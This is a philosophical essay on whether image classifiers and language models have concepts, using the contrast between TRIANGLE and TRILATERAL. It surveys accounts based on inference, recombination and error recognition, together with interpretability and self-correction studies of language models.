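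Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that merely yields the same outputs as a network from one whose steps match the network's activations layer by layer. They argue that there is only one ideal explanation of the second kind. Requiring a layer-by-layer match would rule out many of the rival circuits. But it wouldn't settle how to describe the steps, since "count the corners" and "count the sides" both match classifier A's activations for every closed figure.

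Méloux and colleagues ask whether an account of a model needs to be unique. Uniqueness doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict a classifier's answers, just as physicists don't have to choose between two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. But if one perfect account of a classifier includes a state for three-sidedness and another doesn't, the first account's perfect score is poor evidence that the classifier represents three-sidedness.

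### Several mechanisms at once

The search for one explanation may also go wrong because a network uses several mechanisms. *Position* (2026) lists assumptions that researchers often leave unstated when they swap activations, including that the parts they chose include every causal route to the answer and that the swap doesn't activate parallel circuits that are normally dormant.

A fifth classifier, E, shows what can happen when the first assumption fails. It answers "yes" if the number of corners is 3 or the number of sides is 3. If the engineer sets only the corner count to 4 during a triangle run, E still answers "yes" because the side count is still 3. The same happens if she changes only the side count. Testing one count at a time would therefore lead her to conclude that E uses neither, and she would have to change both together to discover that it uses them. With ten states that might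 each be enough for a "yes", there are 1,023 combinations to try, and a large network may have far more than ten.

Beckmann and Queloz think that language models work in this way on a large scale. A model may have a compact general procedure for a task and also rely on memorised fragments and rough rules of thumb at the same time. They therefore recommend asking which mechanisms handle a particular task in a particular model, rather than whether such models understand in general. A classifier might even use different mechanisms for different inputs, relying on corners for neat drawings and on sides for drawings with rounded corners.

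This mixture needn't count against a classifier's having a concept, though Beckmann and Queloz regard it as a difference from human thought. People recognise a dog sometimes by its shape and sometimes by its bark, and nobody infers that they have two concepts of a dog. Beckmann and Queloz also hold that a concept connects the various ways in which one thing can appear. Suppose that the corner count and the side count in classifier E both feed a later state, which is active if either count is 3, and that the answer depends only on this state. The engineer could confirm this dependence by swapping the state between runs. She would then have found a state that connects two ways of detecting the same thing, which is closer to a concept than either count is. But the state would be tied equally to both counts, so she would have even less reason than before to call it TRIANGLE rather than TRILATERAL.

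## Evidence from inference and recombination

In classifier E, one state connects two ways of detecting triangles, but only the answer "yes" depends on it. Many philosophers think that whether a state expresses a concept depends partly on what else the system can do with it. A child who sees that a figure is a triangle can infer how many matchsticks she would need to build it. She can also recombine the concept with others, for example to imagine a triangular swimming pool, though she has never seen one. Either ability might distinguish concepts that sorting can't.

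### Labels and descriptions

Brandom explains the role of inference with an attic full of boxes that carry red, yellow or green stickers. Someone clearing the attic can see which boxes have matching stickers, but at first he learns nothing more from them. Then he finds out that the owner put red on boxes to throw away, green on boxes to keep and yellow on boxes that need more sorting. He can't tell the colours apart any better than before, but he now knows what follows from each sticker, so he can treat the stickers as descriptions. Brandom takes this idea from Wilfrid Sellars, who wrote in 1958 that words describe objects only because they "locate these objects in a space of implications". On this view, a person who reports that something is red must be able to infer that it is coloured and not wholly green, which the trained parrot can't do.

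More elaborate detection doesn't turn a label into a description. Brandom says a system that learns to respond to complicated combinations of simple features has only mastered a compound label, unless something follows from applying it. A deep classifier may have dozens of layers between the pixels and the word "cat", but they all operate before the label is applied, so they don't add anything that follows from applying it.

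Brandom credits Michael Dummett with the point that an expression has both circumstances in which it is right to apply it and consequences of applying it. Two expressions can share the circumstances but differ in the consequences. For example, whenever a woman has grounds to say "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel", she also has grounds to say "I will write a book about Hegel". But only the second statement implies that lightning won't strike her dead this afternoon. TRIANGLE and TRILATERAL also share their circumstances of application, but they are harder to separate because no possible figure has three angles without three sides, whereas the woman could foresee her book and die before writing it.

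The concepts "three-sided" and "three-angled" might still differ in the inferences they support. In a passage that Brandom quotes, Gottlob Frege held in 1879 that two judgments have the same conceptual content if the same conclusions follow from each when we add the same further premises. Suppose we add the premise that every three-sided figure on this page is red. From "this figure is three-sided" we can conclude by logic alone that the figure is red, but from "this figure is three-angled" we also need geometry. By Frege's criterion, the two judgments have the same content if we allow geometry, but not if we allow only logic. So to separate the concepts by inference, we have to look at which conclusions a thinker draws directly and which need an extra step.

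### Angles and matchsticks

An engineer could look for such steps in a machine. Suppose two systems, F and G, each answer three questions about a figure: whether it is a triangle, how many degrees its angles add up to, and how many matchsticks would form its outline. Each has a state T that is active for all triangles and nothing else. In F, T leads directly to the answer "180 degrees", but leads to "three matchsticks" only through a state that registers three sides. In G, T leads directly to "three matchsticks", but leads to "180 degrees" only through a state that registers three corners. The engineer shows each system a triangle, then blocks its intermediate state and shows it the triangle again.

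| Intermediate state | F: angles | F: matchsticks | G: angles | G: matchsticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| working | 180 | 3 | 180 | 3 |
| blocked | 180 | no answer | no answer | 3 |

F and G might detect triangles in exactly the same way, unlike the classifiers that count corners or sides. They differ in what they do afterwards. If inference determines which concept a classifier uses, this difference is a reason to say that F sorts by TRIANGLE and G by TRILATERAL. The same approach helps with the two nurses who listen for groans. If one fetches a painkiller and the other shuts the door, that is some evidence that the first nurse, not the second, was interested in pain.

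A system might also go straight from T to both answers, as most adults who remember their school geometry probably do. The order of the steps then favours neither concept. Fodor demands a principled way to choose which inferences belong to a concept, and this demand is hard to meet here because every candidate inference about angles has a competing one about sides.

The engineer also assumed that one answer was about angles and another about sides, which she could do because she had asked the questions in words. If she had to interpret T's consequences from the wiring alone, she would face her original problem again, because corners and sides play very similar parts in simple geometry. Every side joins two corners and every corner joins two sides, and that sentence stays true if we swap the words "corner" and "side". A system whose inferences went no further would fit either interpretation.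 Sizes break the symmetry, because the angles of a triangle always add up to 180 degrees, while the lengths of its sides have no fixed total. A system with more varied inferences therefore leaves fewer interpretations open.

An image classifier whose only output is a label draws no such inferences, so the engineer has nothing to block. People draw the consequences, as when a doctor orders a biopsy. A spam filter does act on its label, by moving the message to another folder, and Brandom accepts that the consequences of a description can be practical. But a practical consequence isn't enough, since the thermostat has one too when it turns on the furnace. Brandom requires that a classification can serve as a premise and combine with others. For example, a red sticker leads to one action if the rubbish van is here and to another if it has gone. The spam filter, however, does the same thing with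 every message it labels as spam.

States in the middle of a classifier are slightly better candidates for concepts than its labels, because they can contribute to more than one conclusion. The airplane unit in the scene classifier, for example, helps to identify both airfields and hangars. This doesn't settle whether the steps from such a unit to the labels are anything like inferences.

### Steps that depend on content

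The philosopher Nicholas Shea offers a way to answer that question in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2023). He starts from the idea that a good computational step leads from true representations to others that are true, or likely to be. A step is content-specific if it does this only because of the particular things represented. Going from a certain arrangement of shapes and textures to "train" is content-specific, because it works only as long as trains look like that, and it can't be used to identify cherries. The inference "all sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, so Abe flies" is non-content-specific, because it would work equally well with meerkats and being skittish in place of sparrows and flying.

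Shea's distinction concerns what happens to whole patterns of activation across a layer, not the multiplication and addition that every network performs in the same way whatever its input. He thinks the steps in image classifiers are often content-specific. He cites work by Güçlü and van Gerven suggesting that successive layers turn edges and blobs into contours and textures, and then into parts of objects. If so, different arrangements of edges lead to different shapes, with no general rule that covers them all. Shea regards this as an empirical question on which there was still little research.

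According to Shea, human concepts take part in both kinds of step. A person may go from thinking that something is a whale to thinking that it is a mammal without consulting a general premise. She can also use the same concept in logical reasoning, which applies to any subject. The engineer could test for this difference in system F. Suppose that F stores the premise "a closed figure has as many sides as corners" and applies a general rule to it. If the engineer changes the premise to say, falsely, that a closed figure has one more side than it has corners, F should request four matchsticks to build a triangle. If the step from corners to sides is content-specific, there is no separate premise to change.

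### Free recombination

Gareth Evans proposed a condition on thought that he called the generality constraint. Roughly, someone who can think that one thing is F and that another is G must also be able to think that the first is G. For example, someone who can think that a pool is square and that a sail is triangular should also be able to think that the pool is triangular. If she can't, what she has in mind when she sees the sail isn't a concept she can use elsewhere.

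Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, accepts something like this constraint and tries to explain how people satisfy it. He treats a concept as a label held in working memory, the small store of things a person is currently thinking about. The label gives access to information stored elsewhere in the mind, including facts, images, movements and feelings. Labels combine with one another regardless of what information is attached to them. Shea asks readers to imagine a crab on skis in a graduation gown. They have never come across one, but they can work out that it is probably going downhill and what it might be doing with its claws. They form the thought using general rules of combination and fill in the details from what they know about crabs and skiing.

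On Shea's account, TRIANGLE and TRILATERAL are two concepts for a thinker who has two separate bodies of information, even if both concern the same things, and one concept for a thinker who stores the information together. So a child who has learned about three-cornered figures in one lesson and three-sided figures in another, without connecting them, would have two concepts. An adult who keeps all of this information together would presumably have one, so it would be a mistake to ask whether TRIANGLE or TRILATERAL guides her sorting.

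*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge 2024) describes a more modest condition from Newen and Bartels. They hold that to have the concept RED, an animal needs at least one contrasting colour concept and two contrasting concepts of another kind, such as two shapes, and must be able to combine the colours with the shapes. Their example is Alex, a real parrot that Irene Pepperberg studied. Unlike the imaginary parrot that says "That's red", Alex could say whether two things were the same or different in colour or in shape, even when the things were new to him. The eight figures, with two colours and two shapes, would be enough for such a test. But the single unit trained on them would fail it, because it adds shape and colour into one score and so can't give a separate result for either.

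### Testing image networks for reusable parts

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned several of Fodor's requirements into experiments. The networks are old now, but the design is still instructive. Each picture showed rectangles, ovals or polygons, in a horizontal, vertical or ring-shaped layout, with clean or fuzzy edges. Each of the 18 combinations had a made-up name, such as "dax", and 1,000 training examples. Five image networks, three of them already trained on other pictures, turned each picture into a vector, and a linear classifier predicted the name from the vector. The predictions were right about 98% of the time on sets of new pictures that differed only in layout, shape or edges.

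To find out whether the networks reused their states, the researchers trained a probe for layout on pictures with only one shape and one kind of edge, then tested it on other combinations. If "vertical" has the same internal state with rectangles as with ovals, a probe that learned it from ovals should work for rectangles too. These probes were right about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 33% for layout or shape and 50% for edges. They did better when they had learned from more combinations. When the researchers removed the direction the networks used for one property, such as layout, probes could usually still read the others. These results are roughly what one would expect of recombinable parts, although the only way to combine them was to have all three properties at once.

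All five networks failed the last test. With the layout direction removed, the name classifier should have confused names that differed only in layout, but it still told them apart far more often than chance. Lovering and Pavlick conclude that the names depended on something other than the states their probes had found. The networks might, for instance, have a separate state for each whole combination. In that case, "dax" would be more like one of the 100 separate abilities in Evans's example than like a description with three parts.

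This failure is weak evidence, though. The removal tool deletes only what a linear classifier can find, and the researchers reported results after its first pass, which removes the most prominent direction. Further passes damaged every property at once. Other directions may also have compensated for the one removed. The researchers also added and trained the name classifier themselves, so for the three pretrained networks, the result shows how this added classifier used their vectors, not how the networks use their own states.

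### Finding the word for a description

Language models can be tested in more ways because they can use the same piece of information for many purposes. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (*PNAS*, 2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave a model descriptions, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and checked whether it produced the right words. Before each description, they included examples of other descriptions paired with their words. LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time with one example and 89.5% of the time with 24.

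The model could have been copying patterns from the examples. To test this, the researchers included among the examples the description they would later ask about, paired with a wrong label such as a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other words, it increasingly gave the correct word instead. So it was using the other examples to determine what kind of answer to give, which a fixed table of descriptions and words could not do.

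Xu and colleagues also measured how similar the model's internal vectors were for each pair of concepts. The pattern of similarities stabilized as the number of examples increased, and its correlation with the pattern after 120 examples rose from 0.80 with one example to 0.97 with 24. Across 67 models, closeness to LLaMA3-70B's pattern had a correlation of 0.83 with performance on other tests of language and reasoning. Larger models tended to both match that pattern more closely and perform better, so this doesn't establish that the pattern makes a model reason well.

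The stable pattern is some evidence that the model uses the same concepts in different contexts. But the task can't distinguish TRIANGLE from TRILATERAL, because "a figure with three corners" and "a figure with three sides" should both lead to the answer "triangle". A model could get a perfect score whether it had one internal state for both descriptions or two. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to test how the model uses the vectors in a further task, such as answering a question about angles.

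### One state in several tasks

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) survey experiments on whether language models recombine what they have learned. Researchers often use small artificial languages so they know exactly which combinations a model has seen. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are almost perfect at putting known words into familiar sentence patterns. In 2022 they failed almost completely on unfamiliar patterns, such as phrases nested more deeply than any in training. Researchers later traced part of this failure to accidental features of the tests, and the models improved significantly when they removed those features.

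Some researchers look for the mechanism. If a text says that Ann has a triangle and Bob has a square, a model has to keep track of who has what. Feng and Steinhardt found in 2023 that models can do this by adding abstract tags to their vectors, with matching tags for each owner and their possession. Such a tag can presumably join Ann to a square as easily as to a triangle, so tagging is a good candidate for a non-content-specific step and for the kind of combination that Evans required. Millière and Buckner think that transformers can learn systematic computations of this sort, but they consider it unsettled whether the result is a language of thought like the one Fodor proposed.

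Friedman and Duede (2026) describe another candidate for reuse, the function vector, in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. When a model sees a few examples of a task, researchers can average the outputs of certain components and add them together. The resulting vector seems to represent the task, and its presence causes the model to perform the task. This is clear evidence that a model can apply one internal state to many inputs. But the state stands for a task, such as giving a word's opposite, rather than a kind of thing, such as triangles.

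Piantadosi and Hill draw a bolder conclusion from the abilities of language models, namely that the models learn the roles that give concepts their meaning. They point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machines exist, so its meaning must come from its relations to other concepts, and text is full of evidence about those relations. One of several objections Millière and Buckner list is that if all of a concept's relations matter, a change in any part of the system could change every meaning in it. Another is that statistical connections between words may not amount to inferences, which can be right or wrong, so the models may also need some grasp of correctness.

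### Concepts or stand-ins

Boge proposes a middle position, on which networks have functional concept proxies instead of concepts. A colleague who votes for you at a meeting is your proxy there, but doesn't do the rest of your job. Something in a network is a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks, if it has the same causal role as a concept in all of those tasks but not the same role in at least one other task.

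Boge's evidence that proxies exist includes an experiment by Bau and colleagues on a network that generates pictures. They found units that matched trees, and as they silenced more of these units, fewer trees appeared in the pictures. Boge compares this to Alzheimer's disease. A patient who can't name something is also likely to fail to sort it, define it or match its name to a picture, which suggests that one lost concept had served all of these tasks. The experiment lacks comparable evidence, because Bau and colleagues tested the tree units in only one task. A stronger test would silence one state in a model that can draw, describe and answer questions, and check whether the model then fails at all three for trees but at none of them for houses.

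Boge argues that the network has only proxies by pointing to other units in it, which produced meaningless greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms. If the network treats smudges as belonging in bedrooms just as beds do, he doubts that it has any concept of a bed. He thinks it has merely learned which patterns of pixels occur together. This argument isn't very convincing. Bau and colleagues improved the pictures by silencing the smudge units, so whatever produced the beds could evidently work without those units. People also keep the concept of a bed when they have strange beliefs about beds.

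Boge has a better argument, based on how concepts grow. A student who starts a course on epigenetics may know only that the word sounds like "genetics", but she later connects her concept to dozens of others. A network trained for one fixed objective has much less opportunity to do this. Boge concedes that attributing concepts to networks may become easier to defend as networks come to handle several kinds of input.

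His definition of a proxy is deliberately permissive. He accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for PERSON, although its designers put it there. The notion is therefore of limited use for finding out which concept guides a classifier. If the only task is to sort figures, a state that sorts them perfectly is as good a proxy for TRIANGLE as for TRILATERAL. Adding questions about angles and matchsticks helps only if the state fails some of them, and T in system F doesn't fail any.

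### Similar triangles

Jesse Lopes (2023) thinks that image networks lack something more basic. His paper *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?* uses Edmund Husserl's argument against the theory that we form concepts by noticing similarities and ignoring differences. Cameron Buckner had argued that convolutional networks work this way, since they contain units that summarise nearby activations and discard the details.

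The argument concerns a red triangle, a red square and a green triangle. The red triangle is similar to the square in one respect and to the green triangle in another. To say what unites the two triangles, we have to name the respect in which they are similar, which is being a triangle. A network that has only similarities can represent this similarity only as being like others it has encountered. But those similarities must also be alike in some respect, so the same problem recurs without end. Lopes concludes that such a network can at best represent things as triangle-like. To represent them as triangles, it would also need what Quine called the "apparatus of identity and quantification", including the means to represent "the same one", "another one", "all" and "not".

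A system can group things by a respect without first identifying it, although the regress seems to assume that it can't. Sober's toy groups balls by size because of the holes in its discs, and nothing in it has to identify size first. Training can likewise give a network weights that respond to triangles. This reply defends only the network's ability to sort, and Lopes has a separate reason for denying it concepts. A concept has to be the same each time it occurs, or logic breaks down. Lovering and Pavlick mention Fodor and Pylyshyn's example that if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if "rabbits" stands for exactly the same thing in both premises, not merely something similar. Even if each step in a ten-step chain had a 95% chance of preserving the concept, the whole chain would preserve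 it only about 60% of the time.

Yet similar states can function as identical ones if a mechanism responds to them in the same way. The voltages in a computer chip vary slightly, but the chip treats every voltage in a certain range as a 1, and its logic is exact. A network could in principle do the same with a range of activations. Lopes suggests a related hybrid, in which statistical learning triggers a distinct symbol once it gets close enough to a kind. He also says that people who reject his conclusion could argue that networks recognise things so well that the logical conditions on concepts must be too strict. Lopes thinks this will satisfy people only for a time, because everyone agrees that concepts take part in logical reasoning and a theory of concepts has to explain how. His argument is about image networks, and the tags that language models use to keep track of owners and possessions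 might supply part of what he finds missing.

### Chatbots and the need for behaviour

The dispute depends partly on how we define "concept". In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea replies to the philosopher Sarah Fisher by contrasting human thinking with that of current chatbots. People use concepts to call on systems for moving, seeing, finding their way and evaluating, and they bring the results together in one place. He believes chatbots based on language models don't think in this hybrid way, but he doesn't conclude that they lack concepts. He regards "concept" as a theoretical term that we could define broadly, to include all of these abilities, or narrowly, to require only general-purpose combination. Young children and some computer systems would have concepts in the narrow sense, though without all the powers concepts give human adults. An image classifier that outputs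 one label doesn't seem to have concepts even in the narrow sense, because it doesn't combine that label with anything.

Friedman and Duede doubt that researchers can settle such questions mainly by examining a model's internal states. One example they give is the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it, and this could affect what she does there in much the same way as belief would. To tell the two states apart, we would have to see how she acts outside the trial or when different things are at stake. A probe that separates true statements from false ones would probably respond to either state. They therefore recommend studying how a model behaves across many kinds of conversation, with different prompts, tools and earlier text, and using the results to guide work on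 its internal states.

They support this with a case from neuroscience. Some fish find their way in the dark with weak electric fields. Researchers had studied the fish's responses using signals that covered the whole body. Observations of the fish catching prey suggested that prey produce much narrower signals, and when the researchers tested narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

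Goldstein and Levinstein weigh the evidence differently, pointing out that we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but perfect access to what happens inside them. We need internal access to tell necessarily coextensive concepts apart, because systems F and G give the same answers in every context until someone blocks a state. But the engineer would not have thought to block that state if she hadn't first asked about angles and matchsticks.

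A researcher could combine the two approaches in a chatbot. In one conversation, she asks it to plan a fence along each side of a triangular field, and in another, to put a lamp at each corner. In both conversations, she then replaces the state that seems to represent the field's shape with the corresponding state from a conversation about a square field. If the chatbot now plans four lengths of fence and four lamps, it is using one state for both tasks. If it plans four lamps but only three lengths of fence, she has some reason to connect that state with corners.

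## Evidence from recognising mistakes

If a chatbot planned four lamps for a triangular field because a researcher had made it do so, she would know that the plan was a mistake. If the chatbot then checked the plan, noticed that the field has only three corners and removed the fourth lamp, it would be treating its own answer as something that could be wrong. Some philosophers think nothing can have concepts without this ability. The ability might also settle the case of the immigrant who picked a poisonous mushroom. His choice alone didn't show whether he was trying to pick edible mushrooms and made a mistake, but his horror on learning what he had picked would.

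### A mistake from whose point of view?

Donald Davidson denied that telling things apart amounts to having a concept. If it did, he argued, an earthworm would have the concepts of the edible and the inedible, and a sunflower would have the concepts of day and night. In his view, an earthworm that eats poison hasn't taken one thing for another, even if we call it a mistake, because the poison simply caused it to eat. He said much the same about an imaginary robot that can sense its surroundings, learn, and find its own energy. It could make mistakes only from the point of view of the people who designed it for a purpose.

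Davidson's argument starts from the claim that to apply a concept is to judge that something is of a certain kind. A judgment can be true or false, and he held that nobody can make one without understanding that it might be false. A concept user must therefore grasp the difference between how things are and how she takes them to be. Someone who believes there is a dragon in the closet, opens the door and finds none is surprised because she realises that she was wrong.

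Davidson also used the argument against attempts to find error in behaviour alone. Trainers can teach an octopus to respond differently to the letters V and W. If it later treats a V as a W, they will call that an error. But everything the octopus has done fits some rule, such as one that puts this particular V with the Ws. The fox at dusk raised the same problem. Davidson concluded that a creature makes an error in the relevant sense only if the creature itself can recognise one.

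Davidson thought the ability to recognise mistakes depends on other individuals. Suppose two people hide whenever they see a lion, and each sees the other hiding. One day a tree partly blocks one person's view of the lion, and he reacts as he would to a gazelle. He can check his reaction against the other person's. Comparing their reactions also helps to establish what they are reacting to, because both see the same lion but different light enters their eyes. Davidson thought such encounters were necessary but not sufficient for having concepts. In his view, people fully master the distinction between appearance and reality when they can explain their errors, for example by saying "I thought it was an oasis."

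The most doubtful step is the claim that making a judgment requires understanding that it may be false. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, considers several things Davidson could mean by requiring a concept of belief, from the ability to attribute beliefs to others down to a bare sense that the world is independent of oneself. She argues that on any single reading, research on children and animals shows that the argument is unsound. The premises are all true only if "concept of belief" changes meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. Even if she is right, a sorter's response to its own errors could still be evidence of a concept.

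### A green spoon that belongs in the box

Davidson's requirement also makes it hard to explain how anyone acquires a first concept. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, describes a child who hasn't yet mastered GREEN but follows an adult's example and puts green things in one box. When she picks up a green spoon, she takes it to belong there. She isn't applying the rule "put the green things together", because grasping that rule would require the concept she is still learning. Another child has learned to count by twos from hearing others do it. She says "42" after "40" and would be puzzled by the suggestion of "43", though she may not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" Ginsborg calls this sense of what fits "primitive normativity".

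A parrot could learn to sort green things as reliably as the child. Even if all its training examples were green, opaque and inedible, it would still say "green" when shown a green apple. Ginsborg attributes this to the parrot's nature, and explains the child's choices in the same way. The child differs from the parrot in having a sense of fit, though this sense doesn't cause her to choose the spoon. In an undemanding sense, having the concept GREEN means being reliably disposed to sort green things while taking each placement to be appropriate.

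This yields an account of mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry when adding 68 and 57 may answer 115, which is a mistake by her own standard because she is disposed to regard 125 as the appropriate answer. But a child can have the sense of fit without having the idea of error. If another child says "43" after "40", she can find that it doesn't fit without judging it an error, since the other child might be saying numbers at random. Ginsborg needs this distinction because she uses the sense of fit to explain correctness and error, and her explanation would be circular if the sense of fit required the idea of error.

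Thornton (2021), in *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?*, raises a dilemma for this view. If the child has no conception of what "42" has in common with the earlier numbers, her counting merely happens to accord with a rule, as a parrot's might. If she has some conception, even one she can express only by pointing and giving examples, she already has a limited kind of concept. Thornton prefers the second option. For example, a child's first standard for green might cover the vivid greens of toys but leave her undecided about very dark greens. *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* makes a similar objection, that the view either reduces meaning to dispositions or gives up on reducing it.

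Ginsborg admits that she can't definitively rule out that the child merely has feelings, such as pleasure at the prospect of an adult's approval. She also acknowledges that her account assumes the child can think of something as appropriate. It therefore explains other concepts by relying on the concept of appropriateness, which it doesn't explain. Having that concept is close to the grasp of correctness that Davidson found puzzling.

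The worry about feelings also applies to machines. An engineer could add a lamp that lights up whenever a classifier gives an answer, but nobody would think the lamp gave the classifier a standard for correct answers. In *Naïve normativity*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews suggests that goslings that saw the zoologist Konrad Lorenz first after hatching and then followed him may have had a primitive sense of belonging with him. It is hard to say what evidence would count against this. One reader replied that researchers should study how animals detect and respond to errors.

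### Animals that decline a test

Colin Allen had already proposed something similar. He thinks it is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept of trees, for example, if it systematically tells some trees from some other things, can detect some of its own errors in doing so, and can learn to do better as a result. He offers these conditions as evidence of a concept, not as a definition, just as blood on someone's socks is evidence of murder but not part of what murder is. In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), he argues that only an internal representation can explain how an animal detects its errors, because the animal has to compare its response with something other than how the thing looks at that moment.

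Ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest, but they fail the test because they respond to an acid that dead ants give off and can't distinguish a dead ant from a live one smeared with it. Vervet monkeys do better. They have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and the young sometimes call at the wrong animal but improve with age. But if they improve only because of how the adults react, the adults are detecting the errors. The pigeons that learned to sort tissue slides similarly depended on food to correct them.

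In other experiments, an animal can decline a test. Crystal (2019) describes one from 2007, in which rats judged durations by pressing one of two levers. A correct press earned six pellets, an incorrect one none, and declining three. The rats declined more often as the durations became harder to tell apart. Their accuracy also fell, and it fell further when they had to take the test than when they chose to. A rat that guessed would average three pellets, so declining the hardest tests made the reward certain but no larger on average.

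Researchers have run tests of this general kind on apes, capuchins, macaques, pigeons, rats and a dolphin. Smith, Beran and colleagues say in *Animal Metacognition* that some of the designs are open to the criticism that simple associations could produce the same behaviour. A rat might sort durations into short, middling and long, and decline tests on the middling ones. If the same duration seems different to the rat from one trial to the next, it would take the test only when the duration seemed clearly short or clearly long, which could explain why it is more accurate on tests it chooses to take. The rat also declines before giving any answer, so declining shows at best that it registers a risk of error, whereas Allen's second condition concerns errors already made.

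### Labels from outside

In ordinary supervised training, something other than the classifier detects the errors. For each training figure, the procedure that trained the single unit calculates a change to each weight in proportion to

(y − p) × x

Here y is 1 if the trainer's label is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", p is the unit's probability of "yes", and x is the input to that weight. For a red triangle in the first round, y − p was 1 − 0.57 = 0.43, so that example pushed the weights on shape and colour up. If the trainer had labelled it "no" by mistake, y − p would have been −0.57 and the example would have pushed both weights down, because the unit has no standard of its own by which the label could be wrong.

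After training, the unit receives no more labels, and it will output "yes" for a blue triangle no matter how many times someone shows it one. It meets Allen's first condition and it improved during training, but the improvement didn't come from detecting its own errors. The people who write the labels resemble Davidson's second observer in some ways, but the classifier never observes them reacting to a picture or compares their reactions with its own.

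A machine could check itself without labels. Suppose classifier E, which counts both corners and sides, also compares the two counts. If they are 3 and 4, at least one must be wrong. The machine could then count again and adjust whichever counter had changed its result. It would miss errors when both counts were wrong by the same amount, but Allen requires only that an animal detect some of its errors. If meeting his conditions is good evidence that an animal has a concept, it isn't obvious why it should be worse evidence for a machine. A defender of Davidson would answer that the comparison is another mechanism that reacts to unequal numbers as the worm reacts to poison.

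### Confidence, unfamiliarity and reasons

Real classifiers have features that can look like recognition of error. Most of them output probabilities, and these are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. To measure calibration, researchers often sort N answers into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = (1/N) × [n₁ × |a₁ − c₁| + … + nₖ × |aₖ − cₖ|]

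where n is the number of answers in a group, a is the proportion that are right and c is their average confidence. A classifier that is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence has an error of zero, yet its confidence doesn't help to identify a single mistake. Another might report 100% for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one. Its confidence would identify every mistake, but its calibration error would be about 0.25.

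In practice, a program can also get better at identifying errors without assigning more accurate probabilities. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) describes a program that finds objects in pictures and a second program that estimates which of the first one's results are wrong. Giving the second program access to the first one's internal features helped it identify errors in 15 of 16 conditions, but improved calibration error in only 3 and two other measures of the probabilities in 4 and 5 respectively.

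Other programs flag unfamiliar inputs, for instance by measuring how far they are from the training examples. Such a program would flag the blue triangle, since none of the four training figures was like it, but the unit's "yes" was correct if the trainer wanted triangles. A familiar input can also be misclassified, as the poisonous mushroom was. Confidence is not a reliable sign of familiarity either. If someone gave the single unit 10 for shape and 10 for colour, far outside its training range, its score would be 31 + 30 = 61 and its probability of "yes" would be almost exactly 1.

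Revising an answer for a reason is more demanding than just changing it. Adding random specks to a picture can change a classifier's answer, but the specks are no reason to think that the first answer was wrong. Davidson gives the example of a learner who says "cow" in front of a bull. She may be wrong about the bull, or she may be correctly applying a concept that covers both sexes. If she has also learned the word "udder", we can see whether she applies it to cows and usually not to bulls. We would learn still more if she took back "cow" because she noticed that this animal had no udder. A typical image classifier can't do anything like this, because it receives one picture and has no way to take a further fact into account. A language model can at least read its own answer and produce another.

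### Models that check their own answers

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, put 7,227 general-knowledge questions to the language model Gemma 3 27B. After the model answered each question and stated its confidence, they showed it its answer, asked whether that answer was correct, and then asked for a second answer. The model confirmed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its incorrect ones. More than four in five of the answers it rejected were incorrect. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second.

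The model was better at spotting substituted errors than its own. On a scale where 0 is guessing, it scored 1.67 at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were its own. With substituted wrong answers, the score ranged from 2.57 for plausible ones to 5.08 for ones unrelated to the question. This gap could arise without a bias in the model's own favour, because the wrong answers a model produces are the ones most plausible to it.

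Kumaran and colleagues ask whether a model evaluates an answer with the same signal that produced it. They argue that such a model couldn't conclude it was wrong, because it always chose the most probable answer. This goes too far, since the most probable of many answers may have a probability of only 30%, and is then probably wrong. Their experimental evidence is stronger. Among wrong answers, the model's stated confidence helped predict which ones it would reject, but the probabilities with which it had produced them didn't.

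They also trained probes on the activations at the line break after the answer, which the model processes before it reaches the request to check. Such predictions are often scored by AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen rejected answer scores higher than a randomly chosen confirmed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Among the wrong answers, the probe scored 0.96 in one analysis and 0.89 in another, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of outward signals. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, restoring the activations at the line break brought back the model's ability to detect errors, so these activations seem to contribute to its verdict. But a state can lead to the verdict "wrong" without accurately tracking which answers are wrong, and this model missed two-thirds of its errors.

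The researchers suggest that the state also encodes whether the model has the knowledge to correct itself. Among wrong answers that the model changed, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.61 which changes would succeed, while the outward signals did no better than chance. The difference is real but small, so it is weak support for a claim about the model's knowledge.

Other studies suggest caution about how much internal states add. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, found that adding internal states to all the information available from a model's output raised AUROC by only about 0.004 on open questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. A state may also predict errors because it reflects how hard a question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that early in a model's reasoning, internal states added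 little once question difficulty was taken into account. They could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

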